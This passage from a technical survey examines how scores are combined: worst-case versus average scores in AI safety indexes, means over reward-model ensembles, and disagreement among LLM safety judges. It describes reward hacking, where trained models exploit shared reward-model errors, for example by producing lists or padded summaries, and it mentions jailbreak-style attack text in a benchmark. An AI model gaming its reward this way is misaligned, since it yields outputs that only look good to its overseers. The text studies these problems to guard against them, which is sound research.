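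Each model first answers the original item. Emmerson and colleagues leave this result out of the final score because a model may have seen a public benchmark during training. They then test four altered versions of the request. One paraphrases it, one switches between formal and casual language, one frames it differently (for example, as "How would one do this?"), and one asks the model to reconsider its first answer. In a fifth version, the request comes up during a simulated job, along with a system prompt, documents and earlier messages.

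Dashboard users can switch between two scores, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The average counts every version of each item, while the worst-case score takes the lowest result for each item and averages those. Switching from the average to the worst-case score lowers every model's score by between 15 and 37 points.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
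| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B have the same average, but their worst-case scores are more than 14 points apart. To see how, suppose a test has ten requests in five versions each, and a model fails ten of the fifty. Its average is 80 regardless of which ten it fails. Its worst-case score is also 80 if it fails every version of two requests, but 0 if it fails one version of each request. The gap between Llama and Gemma suggests that Llama's failures are spread over more requests, while Gemma tends to fail several versions of the same ones.

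The worst-case score penalizes scattered failures more heavily than concentrated ones, while a geometric or harmonic mean across categories does the reverse. The worst-case score suits settings where a user may rephrase a request until one version works, because that user needs only one unsafe answer. It does not guard against a model that is reliable on most topics but consistently fails on one.

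The minimum also depends on how many versions the testers try. If a model handles each version safely with probability 0.9, independently of the others, its average is 90 however many versions there are, but its expected worst-case score is 59 with five versions and 35 with ten. Worst-case scores from two indexes are therefore comparable only if both use the same number of versions, and a drop of 15 points or more comes partly from taking the minimum of five noisy results.

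Some altered requests no longer test the same harm as the original, which adds to the problem. A human rater compared 96 altered requests with their originals and found that 83% preserved the harm. For harmful manipulation, only half of the sampled paraphrases and half of the sampled changes of register preserved it, although each of these two figures is based on eight pairs. Averaging dilutes such mistakes, while taking the minimum keeps any that happen to lower the score. This may be one reason manipulation is the lowest-scoring category for seven of the nine providers.

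Even the average depends on how the versions are weighted. It is the mean of two numbers, one for the four altered versions together and one for the simulated job, so the job counts four times as much as each altered version. If all five counted equally, Gemma would average about 76.1 and Llama 72.5, and they would no longer tie.

Despite these differences, the 18 models rank in almost the same order by worst-case score as by average score. The rank correlation is 0.99 (1 means the same order), and no model moves more than two places. Switching to worst-case scores has a much larger effect on how many models clear a fixed pass mark, because that depends on the level of the scores. Sixteen models have average scores above 60, but only seven have worst-case scores above 60.

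Ranking models by their lowest score instead of their average can reverse the order, even with only two test conditions. In a smaller experiment, Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, with and without automatically added text meant to break the safeguards. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.913 without the attack and 0.625 with it, while Llama 3 8B scored 0.727 and 0.630. Claude leads on the average of the two conditions, 0.769 to 0.679, but Llama leads by 0.005 on the lower score.

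### Four means for nine providers

Emmerson and colleagues take the minimum over versions, then use only arithmetic means. They average the tests in each category and then average the four categories, so a strong category can still offset a weak one. In the worst-case view, for example, xAI scores 71.2 for cyber offence and 41.4 for manipulation, but 59.6 overall.

The next table shows the results of combining the category scores differently in the last step. The arithmetic means are those on the dashboard. The other columns are new calculations from the four category scores that Emmerson and colleagues publish for each provider.

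| Provider | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 | 73.0 | 72.3 | 59.8 |
| OpenAI | 67.5 | 66.8 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| xAI | 59.6 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 41.4 |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 48.1 |
| Google | 50.9 | 50.1 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | 48.0 | 47.6 | 39.1 |
| Meta | 33.9 | 33.8 | 33.7 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek | 31.6 | 31.1 | 30.5 | 23.5 |
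| Mistral | 17.9 | 15.9 | 14.2 | 9.4 |

Seven of the nine providers lose less than one point when the geometric mean replaces the arithmetic mean. The only change in the order is that Z.ai overtakes xAI, which happens when the power-mean exponent falls from 1 (the arithmetic mean) to about 0.6. Google and Alibaba swap only when the exponent falls below about −4.8, well past the geometric mean at 0. The gaps between xAI and Z.ai are too small to conclude that either is safer, since even a simple pass rate of 60% on 1,188 items has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

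The order is so stable mainly because providers that score higher in one category tend to score higher in the others. The nine providers form 36 pairs, and in 31 of them one provider scores at least as high as the other in all four categories. No mean that rises with every score can reverse such a pair, whatever its generator or weights. Anthropic scores at least as high as each of the other eight providers in every category, so it ranks first under any such mean.

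In each of the other five pairs, each provider scores higher than the other in at least one category. The order flips if the new mean lowers the leader's score more than its rival's and the difference between the two drops is larger than the leader's lead in the arithmetic mean. For the geometric mean, the earlier approximation from the variance gives a drop of 1.05 points for xAI, whose category scores range from 41.4 to 71.2, and 0.37 for Z.ai, whose scores range from 48.1 to 65.0. The difference of 0.68 is larger than xAI's lead of 0.3, so the order flips. In the other four pairs, the order stays the same because the lead is at least 2.3 points, more than any difference in the drops.

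The dashboard does contain a geometric mean, but it combines safety with capability. If s is a model's safety score and c its score on an outside index of capability, the combined score is

s^(1 − w) · (100 − c)^w,

where the user sets the weight w between 0 and 1. A higher capability lowers the result, on the reasoning that a capable model can do more damage. With w = 0.5, a model with a perfect safety score of 100 and a capability of 90 gets 31.6, while a model with a safety score of 50 and a capability of 20 gets 63.2.

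This formula treats high capability as a danger in itself, even in a model that never misbehaves. If a model can cause harm only when it is both capable and prone to misbehave, it is better to multiply the two dangers, 100 − s and c, so that the result is zero when either one is zero. The published formula makes more sense for someone who doubts that a model with a high safety score will behave as safely outside the test.

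Readers may not notice how much such settings matter. Of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represents. Only 14 said they understood how choosing the average or the worst case can change how to interpret a ranking, and only 10 said they understood what the score does not represent.

### Spread inside the categories

Much of the unevenness in these results is between benchmarks in the same category, and the published index hides it by averaging those benchmarks into one score. The CBRN score, for instance, is the mean of the scores on HarmBench, which contains direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, and SOSBench, which contains requests for help specific enough to be useful in practice.

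| Provider | HarmBench | SOSBench | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96.2 | 68.6 | 82.4 | 81.2 |
| xAI | 95.5 | 35.4 | 65.4 | 58.1 |
| Z.ai | 95.3 | 30.3 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Google | 97.2 | 24.6 | 60.9 | 48.9 |
| Mistral | 18.8 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 0 |

Google has the highest HarmBench score of the nine providers, but its score is three quarters lower on the more specific requests. Its category score of 60.9 is far from both results. Using the geometric mean to calculate this category score would lower it by 12 points, whereas using it to combine the four categories would lower Google's overall score by only 0.8 points. A tester who uses a failure-sensitive mean only in the last step will therefore miss most of what it could reveal.

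The nine providers in this category still rank in the same order under both means. SOSBench is harder for all of them, and the providers that do worse on it mostly have lower averages already. Large differences within each provider's results don't change a ranking unless the providers also differ in how uneven their results are, by more than the gap between their averages.

Grouping the tests into categories has a larger effect than the choice between the arithmetic and geometric means. Each of the four categories gets a quarter of the total weight, so the single loss-of-control test counts as much as the 11 manipulation tests combined. If all 17 graded tests had equal weight, Z.ai would lead xAI by 53.1 to 50.6. Taking the geometric mean of the four categories puts Z.ai ahead by only 0.5.

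A failure-sensitive mean can mislead when applied to single tests, because the tests with the lowest scores influence it most. One of the manipulation tests asks a model about human rights twice, once after telling it to defend individual liberty and once after telling it to defend state authority. A wide gap between the answers counts as failure, and xAI scores 0.2. If it scored 31.4, as Z.ai does, its arithmetic mean over the 11 manipulation tests would rise by 7% and its geometric mean by 58%. But the gap may partly reflect obedience to the two instructions, which is not the most serious failure in the index. Before using the geometric mean on single tests, a tester should check that a score near zero on each one indicates a severe failure.

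### When a different mean changes the ranking

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of general capability, shows similar results with more models. It tests how well 26 language models work with very long texts, using three categories of tasks: basic operations such as retrieval, practical applications, and broader assessments. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three category scores, chosen so that two strong categories would not hide a weak one. For scores of 90, 90 and 30, the arithmetic mean is 70 and the harmonic mean is 54 (the paper miscalculates it as 50.6).

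They then recomputed the ranking with other rules. The table compares each rule with the harmonic mean for texts of up to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

| Rule for the last step | Rank correlation with the harmonic mean | Largest move |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.998 | 2 places |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.995 | 3 places |
| Minimum | 0.945 | 7 places |

In tests of up to a million tokens, the correlations are even higher, at 0.997 for the arithmetic mean and 0.988 for the minimum. Huang and colleagues conclude that the harmonic mean is a cautious default, not a critical assumption.

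That is right for their ranking as a whole because the scores are widely spread. The 26 models range from 33 to 78 points, so most pairs are much further apart than any plausible difference between their drops. Strong models also tend to be strong in all three categories. A rank correlation over such a wide range is almost always close to 1, so it is little help to a buyer choosing between two neighbors in the table. The arithmetic and harmonic means could still rank those two models differently.

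The test also varied the mean only in the last step. Before that step, *ATLAS* takes arithmetic means over tasks and weighted averages over text lengths. Over the full range of lengths, GPT-5.2 scores 98 on learning from examples in the text and 31 on answering questions about the text, and both scores count toward the same category. Their arithmetic mean is 64 and their harmonic mean is 47, but the published comparison does not apply the harmonic mean to them.

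In Huang and colleagues' results, the choice of which scores to average affected the rankings more than the averaging method did. Extending the range from 128,000 to a million tokens changed the rank of 20 of the 26 models, and GPT-5.2 fell from fourth to eighth. Leaving out the broader assessments category moved one model up six places.

The same holds for the safety indexes. The Future of Life Institute ranks nine companies on their safety practices, and Emmerson and colleagues rank the same nine on how their models behave. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.75. xAI is seventh on practices and third on behavior, while Meta is fourth on practices and seventh on behavior. Replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean in the last step of Emmerson and colleagues' method produces a ranking that has a correlation of 0.98 with their original one.

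The choice of mean matters for models A and B from the earlier example because their averages are close and only A's scores are uneven. Results like A's do occur in safety tests, as in *Boiling the Frog*. They are most likely to affect a ranking when the competing models have similar averages and the categories are narrow enough that a complete failure isn't averaged with better results in the same category.

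## Combining the outputs of several reward models

A developer may train several reward models on the same preferences to reduce errors, or train separate ones for different goals or groups of people. The training algorithm still needs one number for each response. Unlike pass rates, most reward model scores have no natural zero, which narrows the choice of mean.

### A different zero for every prompt

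Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual statistical assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers response y to response z for prompt x with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

and r is the reward. A lead of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, so the unit has a definite meaning. The zero has none. Adding a constant C(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves all the differences, and so all the probabilities, unchanged. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, and no amount of comparison data can determine it.

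A geometric mean needs positive scores and a true zero, and these rewards have neither. As with ratings that have a fixed unit and an arbitrary zero, the only suitable means are the translation-invariant ones, which are the arithmetic and the exponential. The exponential mean is therefore the natural choice for a developer who wants low rewards to count for more.

Some reward models learn from labels on single responses, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Their scores do have a meaningful zero, and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers can combine them without adjustment.

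### When each model has its own zero

Translation invariance holds only when the same constant is added to every model's scores. Two reward models trained separately can have different constants for the same prompt. Suppose they score one response (3, 1) and another (2, 2). Adding 5 to all of the second model's scores leaves its preferences unchanged.

| Rule | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 6) | (2, 7) |
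|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Exponential mean, b = 1 | 1.57 | 2 | 3.64 | 2.69 |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The arithmetic mean rises by 2.5 for both responses, so they remain tied. Under the minimum, the second response leads before the change and the first leads after it, because the second model's scores are now too high to be the lowest. The exponential mean reverses the ranking in the same way. Adding c to one model's scores multiplies its term in the formula by exp(−c/b), which is 0.0067 here, so the arbitrary offset acts as a weight and the second model loses almost all its influence. The example agrees with Aczél and Roberts's result that inputs with a common unit and independent zeros permit only the arithmetic mean.

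Before using any other rule, a developer has to give the models' rewards a common zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues call the median and the minimum "meaningless" if the constants differ between models. They add a small penalty during training on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which pulls that sum toward 0. A developer can also subtract the reward of a reference response to the same prompt, which cancels the C(x) that both rewards contain.

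*RVPO* (2026) is a training method that applies an exponential mean to several rewards. It standardizes each reward across a group of responses to the same prompt, which removes the offset and puts rewards with different units on one scale. But a standardized reward depends on the other responses in the group, so a response can score −2 on harmlessness because it is slightly worse than the rest, even if all of them are harmless.

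### A reward chosen by an adversary

A second justification for the exponential mean does not depend on units. Training searches for responses with high rewards, and the reward models will overrate some of them. A cautious developer might therefore assume that the errors are unfavorable, within limits. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) turns this assumption into a formula using an adversary like the one who chose the weights for hazards of unknown severity, except that this one decides how much to trust each reward model.

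For K reward models with scores r₁, …, r_K and weights q₁, …, q_K that add up to 1, the adversary minimizes

q₁r₁ + … + q_K·r_K + b·[q₁·log(K·q₁) + … + q_K·log(K·q_K)].

The part in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the weights from equal weights, and b is the adversary's penalty per unit of divergence. The solution takes three steps.

1. Let Z be the average of exp(−rᵢ/b) over the models, and let wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/b)/(K·Z). The wᵢ add up to 1, and solving for the score gives rᵢ = −b·log Z − b·log(K·wᵢ).
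2. Substituting this into the total leaves −b·log Z + b·[q₁·log(q₁/w₁) + … + q_K·log(q_K/w_K)].
3. The new bracket is the KL divergence of q from w. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if q = w. The adversary therefore chooses w, and the lowest total is −b·log Z.

If r can follow any probability distribution, the same argument gives the pessimistic reward −b·log E[exp(−r/b)], which is the exponential mean.

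If five models score a response 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and −2.0, the arithmetic mean is 2.0, which looks acceptable, and the minimum is −2.0. At b = 1, the adversary puts 97% of the weight on the model that scored it −2.0. This lowers the weighted average to −1.87 but adds a penalty of 1.45, so the pessimistic reward is −0.42.

A very large b penalizes unequal weights heavily, so the result is close to the arithmetic mean. As b approaches 0, the result again approaches the minimum. *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) uses the same formula for a different problem, finding a change to an application that would lead several models to accept it, and treats the constant as a single parameter that controls caution.

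A developer could instead set a fixed limit on the adversary's KL divergence. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) shows that each limit corresponds to one value of b, provided the scores are not all equal, but that value depends on the scores. With a limit of 1.45, the five scores above give −1.87, because the result no longer includes a penalty for the adversary's choice of weights. Multiplying every score by 10 would give −18.7. This version is homogeneous and translation invariant, so by the result Marichal reports it must violate the replacement axiom, unless the limit is so small that it yields the mean or so large that it yields the minimum.

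Uncertainty alone does not justify pessimism. Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula with the opposite signs, b·log E[exp(r/b)], by treating a response's chance of being optimal as exp(r/b) and averaging that chance over the possible rewards. For the five scores it gives 2.78 at b = 1, well above the arithmetic mean. The argument for the pessimistic formula therefore depends on the claim that training favors overrated responses.

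The derivation does not determine b either. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the coefficient of another penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the original. They acknowledge that the two constants have different roles.

### Subtracting the variance

Many developers subtract a multiple of the variance across the models from the arithmetic mean. If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance v, this equals the pessimistic reward when the multiple is 1/(2b), because log E[exp(−r/b)] is then −μ/b + v/(2b²), and multiplying by −b gives μ − v/(2b). For other distributions, the formula omits terms that reflect skewness and heavy tails.

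Leaving them out can make a large difference. For the five scores above, the table compares the exact formula with the normal approximation, using the sample variance (the sum of squared deviations divided by K − 1).

| b | Exponential mean | Mean minus variance/(2b) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.75 |
| 1 | −0.42 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −3.01 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −23.0 |

At b = 0.5, the approximation is already below the lowest of the five scores. Hahami and colleagues observe that no weighting of the five models could produce a value that low.

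The variance penalty also violates monotonicity. Suppose all five models give a response 3, so the combined reward is 3. If one model raises its score to 8, the mean rises to 4, but the sample variance rises from 0 to 5. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit of variance, the combined reward falls to 1.5, even though no model lowered its score. If the variance is computed by dividing by K instead of K − 1, the combined reward still falls, to 2. The exponential mean at b = 1 rises from 3 to 3.22 for the same change.

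The penalty is reasonable for an ensemble whose five models estimate the same quantity. A lone score of 8 is then a warning, because strong disagreement suggests that the response is unlike anything in the models' training data, and the four scores of 3 may be unreliable too. This argument fails when the five rewards measure different goals, because there is nothing suspicious about a response becoming more helpful without becoming less honest.

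Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles because skewness and heavy tails are hard to estimate from a few scores. But they also calculate that the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models. The exponential mean of five scores is also noisy and tends to be too optimistic, but it always stays between the lowest and highest score and never falls when a score rises.

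### What happened in experiments

Researchers test these rules by optimizing against a set of reward models and then measuring quality separately. They optimize either with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest combined reward, or with reinforcement learning, usually with a KL penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. If optimization goes too far, the combined reward keeps rising while actual quality falls, which is called overoptimization or reward hacking.

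Early results favored cautious rules. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to simulate human judgment. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on its preferences for 46,000 prompts, varying only the random seed within each ensemble. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the preferences to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 responses, the final score given by the large model was about 30% higher for ensembles of 44-million-parameter models than for single models, and about 75% higher when preferences were flipped. With flipped preferences, selecting responses by the arithmetic mean led to overoptimization, while using the minimum or a variance penalty did not.

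In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum of the reward models' outputs or penalizing their variance reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing it required a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion with real human preferences. They pretrained five language models of each size with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, so that they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model. The table shows results for five separately pretrained members in best-of-n sampling. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred the selected response to one from the original model.

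| Rule | Summaries, small reward models | Summaries, large reward models | Assistant answers, large reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Arithmetic mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The more cautious rules did slightly better than the others with the small models, whose scores were probably noisier, and slightly worse with the large ones. Every rule did better than a single model.

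Pretraining the reward models separately often mattered as much as the rule for combining their outputs. For summaries with large reward models, it raised the win rate of the arithmetic mean from 87.3% to 90.0%, more than the difference between the best and worst rules. For assistant answers, it added only 1.1 points, less than the choice of rule did. The effect was largest in reinforcement learning with small reward models and a weak KL penalty. There, the evaluator's average reward for assistant answers was −0.35 with a single reward model, 0.04 with the mean of an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 1.22 with the mean of a separately pretrained ensemble. Using the mean minus the standard deviation in the last case lowered the average reward to 0.64.

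Ensembles are still the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) use the minimum reward without training separate reward models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on the comparisons themselves, and the resulting change in a response's log-probability is used as its reward. Barla and colleagues split the comparisons into separate parts, train one model on each, adjust for each model's offset on the prompt, and take the minimum of their rewards.

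Under ordinary DPO, the win rate against the original model rose for a few epochs (passes through the data) and then dropped sharply. With the minimum over two or three models, it rose and then held steady. At its best epoch, training with the minimum won 76.1% of comparisons when the base model was Llama and 87.2% when it was Mistral. The better of two rival methods for preventing overoptimization won 70.7% and 82.8%. Adding more members to the ensemble eventually worsened the results for two of the base models, because each member had less data to learn from. These results compare the minimum with other training methods, not with an average over the same members, so they are stronger evidence for caution in general than for the minimum in particular.

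In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) compared rules for combining scores by applying them to the same scores. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 mathematics problems, and five evaluators scored them. Of the 120 problems held back for testing, 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32.

| Rule for choosing one answer | Correct choices out of 120 |
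|---|---|
| Best single evaluator | 9 |
| Confounder-aware method (CARE) | 11 |
| Arithmetic mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on the errors' covariance | 13 |

The arithmetic mean got one fewer problem right than the three rules above it, a difference far too small to be meaningful. The language model also solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage for one of the rules. The test does show that all of the rules fell far short of the 44 correct choices available.

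### Errors that all the models share

No mean can correct an error that every reward model makes. If a bad response deserves 0 and all five models give it 3, every mean of those scores is 3. The minimum is also 3, and a variance penalty subtracts nothing because the scores are identical.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness with an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short and vague when it was for factual accuracy. All members of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Reinforcement learning moves the responses away from the data the reward models were trained on, and the models can all extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

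Afrin and Shihab describe the limit with a standard formula. If J evaluators have errors with variance s and average correlation ρ, the error of their arithmetic mean has variance

s·[1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J].

As J grows, this approaches s·ρ, not 0. The ensemble is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)·ρ) independent evaluators. In one of their tests, four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, which would limit even an unlimited number of evaluators to the equivalent of 1.8. The true number may be somewhat higher, because they had to estimate quality with another learned model, and any noise in that estimate looks like an error shared by all the evaluators.

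They also prove that a developer cannot detect a shared error from the scores alone. Suppose some responses are 2 points worse than the developer believes, and every model overrates them by 2 points more than the developer believes. The scores are then the same as if the developer were right, and so is anything computed from them, including the disagreement between models. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as human checks or problems with verifiable answers. A developer worried about severe failures should spend money on such evidence, or on more varied reward models, before refining the mean.

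### A soft "and" across goals

A developer with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness usually wants responses that are good on both. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from this aim. They call a response good on a goal if a person would prefer it to a reference response on that goal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's reward. If the judgments about different goals are independent once the response is known, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product. Taking logarithms gives the combined reward

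log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙ,ref).

Ranking responses by the geometric mean of the probabilities suits cases where failing on any goal makes a response unacceptable. The geometric mean is valid here because the probabilities have a true zero and subtracting the reference cancels each prompt's offset.

Wang and colleagues compare a response that has probability 0.9 of being good on each of two goals with one that has probability 0.45 on the first goal and 0.99 on the second. The raw rewards, measured from the reference, are 2.20 and 2.20 for the first response and −0.20 and 4.60 for the second. Both pairs add up to about 4.4, so summing raw rewards scores the two responses equally. But the first response has a 0.81 probability of being good on both goals, and the second only 0.45. With a KL penalty of strength 1, training on the transformed rewards multiplies the probability of the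 first response relative to the second by about 1.8.

The transformation also limits what a model can gain by improving an already good response. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies its relative probability by 10 under the raw reward but by only 1.01 under the transformed one. A reward model is unlikely to measure such a small improvement reliably, so the transformation reduces the incentive to exploit the reward model's errors.

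If d is the reward minus the reference, the generator log σ(d) has an Arrow-Pratt measure of σ(d). This measure is close to 1 far above the reference, where the rule behaves like an exponential mean with b = 1, and close to 0 far below it, where the rule behaves like an arithmetic mean. The soft "and" therefore gives weak protection against one severe failure when the responses being compared are all poor. A response 10 below the reference on one goal and 2 below on the other gets −12.13, while a response 6 below on both gets −12.00. The exponential mean at b = 1 separates them much more clearly, with −9.31 and −6.

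Wang and colleagues trained one small reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They counted a response as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the original model's median on both goals. The transformed sum produced more successes than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both in best-of-n sampling and in reinforcement learning. It helped even when the trained model stayed close to the original and there was little reward hacking to prevent, so part of the gain seems to come from balancing the goals.

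In a further test on helpfulness alone, applying the log-sigmoid function without subtracting a reference gave worse results than the raw reward, which confirmed how much the zero matters. Subtracting the reference without applying the function made no difference. The reference also acts as a weight. If it is low for one goal, responses pass it easily, so further gains on that goal count for little and training concentrates on the others. Wang and colleagues used a canned refusal as the reference when training for harmlessness alone, and the 85th percentile of the original model's scores when training for helpfulness alone. They chose different levels when combining the goals.

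*RVPO* balances goals with the exponential mean instead. A small change in reward i changes the combined reward by wᵢ times as much, where wᵢ is the weight from the adversary's solution. A goal on which the response scores poorly therefore dominates the training signal, and its weight falls as its score approaches the others.

### Rewards from different people

Reward models that represent different people can disagree without any of them being wrong. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) show that a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons can miss a compromise. In one example, half of a population values options A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Each option beats each other option half the time in the pooled data, so the data don't identify B as the compromise. The arithmetic mean of the two groups' rewards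 doesn't either, because it is 0.5 for every option. The geometric mean and the minimum both select B, because each is 0.5 for B and 0 for A and C.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) bases its choice of mean on six axioms. Cousins also uses five of them: monotonicity, symmetry, continuity, independence from people who are indifferent between the options, and the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle. The sixth is that adding the same constant to everyone's reward never changes the ranking.

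The resulting rules are the arithmetic mean at α = 0 and otherwise (1/α)·log of the average of exp(α·rᵢ), which is the exponential mean with b = −1/α. Park and colleagues also give the formula for positive α, where it approaches the maximum as α grows, but the transfer principle excludes these values because they favor inequality. Cousins replaces the condition about adding a constant with one about multiplying by a constant, and this change alone leads to power means.

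Zhong and colleagues use power means, which need positive rewards, so they add a constant to every reward. They note that different constants can lead to different choices. For example, suppose the compromise B is worth 0.45 to each group. Without a constant, the geometric mean selects B, because A and C each give one group 0. With a constant above about 2.03, it selects A or C. The exponential mean with b = 1 selects B whatever the constant. Harsanyi's theorem would favor the arithmetic mean, and so A or C, but only if the rewards were utilities in the sense the theorem requires.

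Park and colleagues connect averages of rewards with averages of people's choice probabilities. They use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options and in which a person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(r). The exponential of an exponential mean is a power mean of the exp(rᵢ), with exponent α. The arithmetic mean of rewards corresponds to the geometric mean of probabilities, so an option's average already falls sharply if one person would almost never choose it.

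The axiom about adding a constant does not help when each person's rewards have their own zero. If the scores (3, 1) and (2, 2) come from two people, adding 5 to the second person's rewards still reverses the order under the exponential mean, and comparisons between responses do not show whether that person is better off overall. The unit is also uncertain, because a Bradley-Terry reward measures how consistently someone chooses. A person with firm opinions about trivial matters can therefore have larger rewards than a person with much more at stake.

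One remedy, from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, is to subtract each person's lowest reward before taking a geometric mean. In the example, this changes the scores to (1, 0) and (0, 1), a tie. But the result depends on each person's worst available option. If a third option is worth 2 to the first person and −3 to the second, the scores of the original two options become (1, 4) and (0, 5), and the first option wins.

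People may also misreport their preferences. Under the exponential mean at b = 1, the first person in the example prefers the (3, 1) option, but it loses by 1.57 to 2. That person can change the outcome by exaggerating the other option's faults. Reporting −5 instead of 2 lowers its result from 2 to −4.31. Exaggerating the merits of the (3, 1) option doesn't work, since even a reported reward of 100 raises its result only to 1.69. The arithmetic mean is vulnerable to both kinds of exaggeration. Park and colleagues propose charging people a cost that depends on their reports and makes honesty their best strategy.

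## Combining the ratings of several evaluators

Evaluators often disagree about whether an output is safe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models as judges and found that any two of them gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the samples in a safety dataset. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven judges labeled responses as harmful or safe, and their agreement was only about 0.23 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

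*Do Encoders Suffice?* resolved disagreements between judges by majority vote. That works well if the judges are answering the same question and their errors are random. But if one judge has noticed a fault that the others missed, a vote or an average hides the most useful rating.

### Noise, or a fault that others missed

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label, such as variation caused by inattentive raters or unclear instructions. Averaging the ratings of n judges divides the typical error by √n if their errors are independent and equally large. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a paper on clinical safety, points out that ratings can also vary widely because only some experts have caught a hidden hazard. In that case, adding judges who cannot see the hazard makes the average less accurate.

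Repeated ratings help to show whether a verdict is noise. If a judge calls an output unsafe once and safe the next four times, the first verdict was probably noise, though a verdict that stays the same can still be wrong. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore measures each judge's consistency with itself separately from its consistency with other judges. A language model with its randomness turned off will mostly give the same verdict each time, so the tester has to vary something irrelevant, such as the wording of the prompt. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of a small model's verdicts and 14.7% of a much stronger model's.

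To check for consistent mistakes, the tester needs each judge's error rates on cases with known labels. Suppose three judges each miss 30% of unsafe outputs and flag 5% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. A flag is 0.70/0.05 = 14 times as likely for an unsafe output as for a safe one, and a pass is 0.30/0.95 = 0.316 times as likely. Suppose also that 10% of outputs are unsafe, and that one judge flags an output that the other two pass. The odds that this output is unsafe are 1/9 × 14 × 0.316² = 0.155, a probability of 13%.

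Now suppose the flag concerns a chemistry error, and the two judges who passed the output miss 90% of such errors. Their passes carry almost no information, and the probability that the flag is correct rises to 58%. The votes are the same in both cases, so the tester has to know which kinds of error each judge can detect.

Methods that infer competence from votes alone can mistake dissenting raters for poor ones. *NUTMEG* (2025) found that standard models of rater quality can make this error in simulations where a minority of raters systematically disagreed with the majority.

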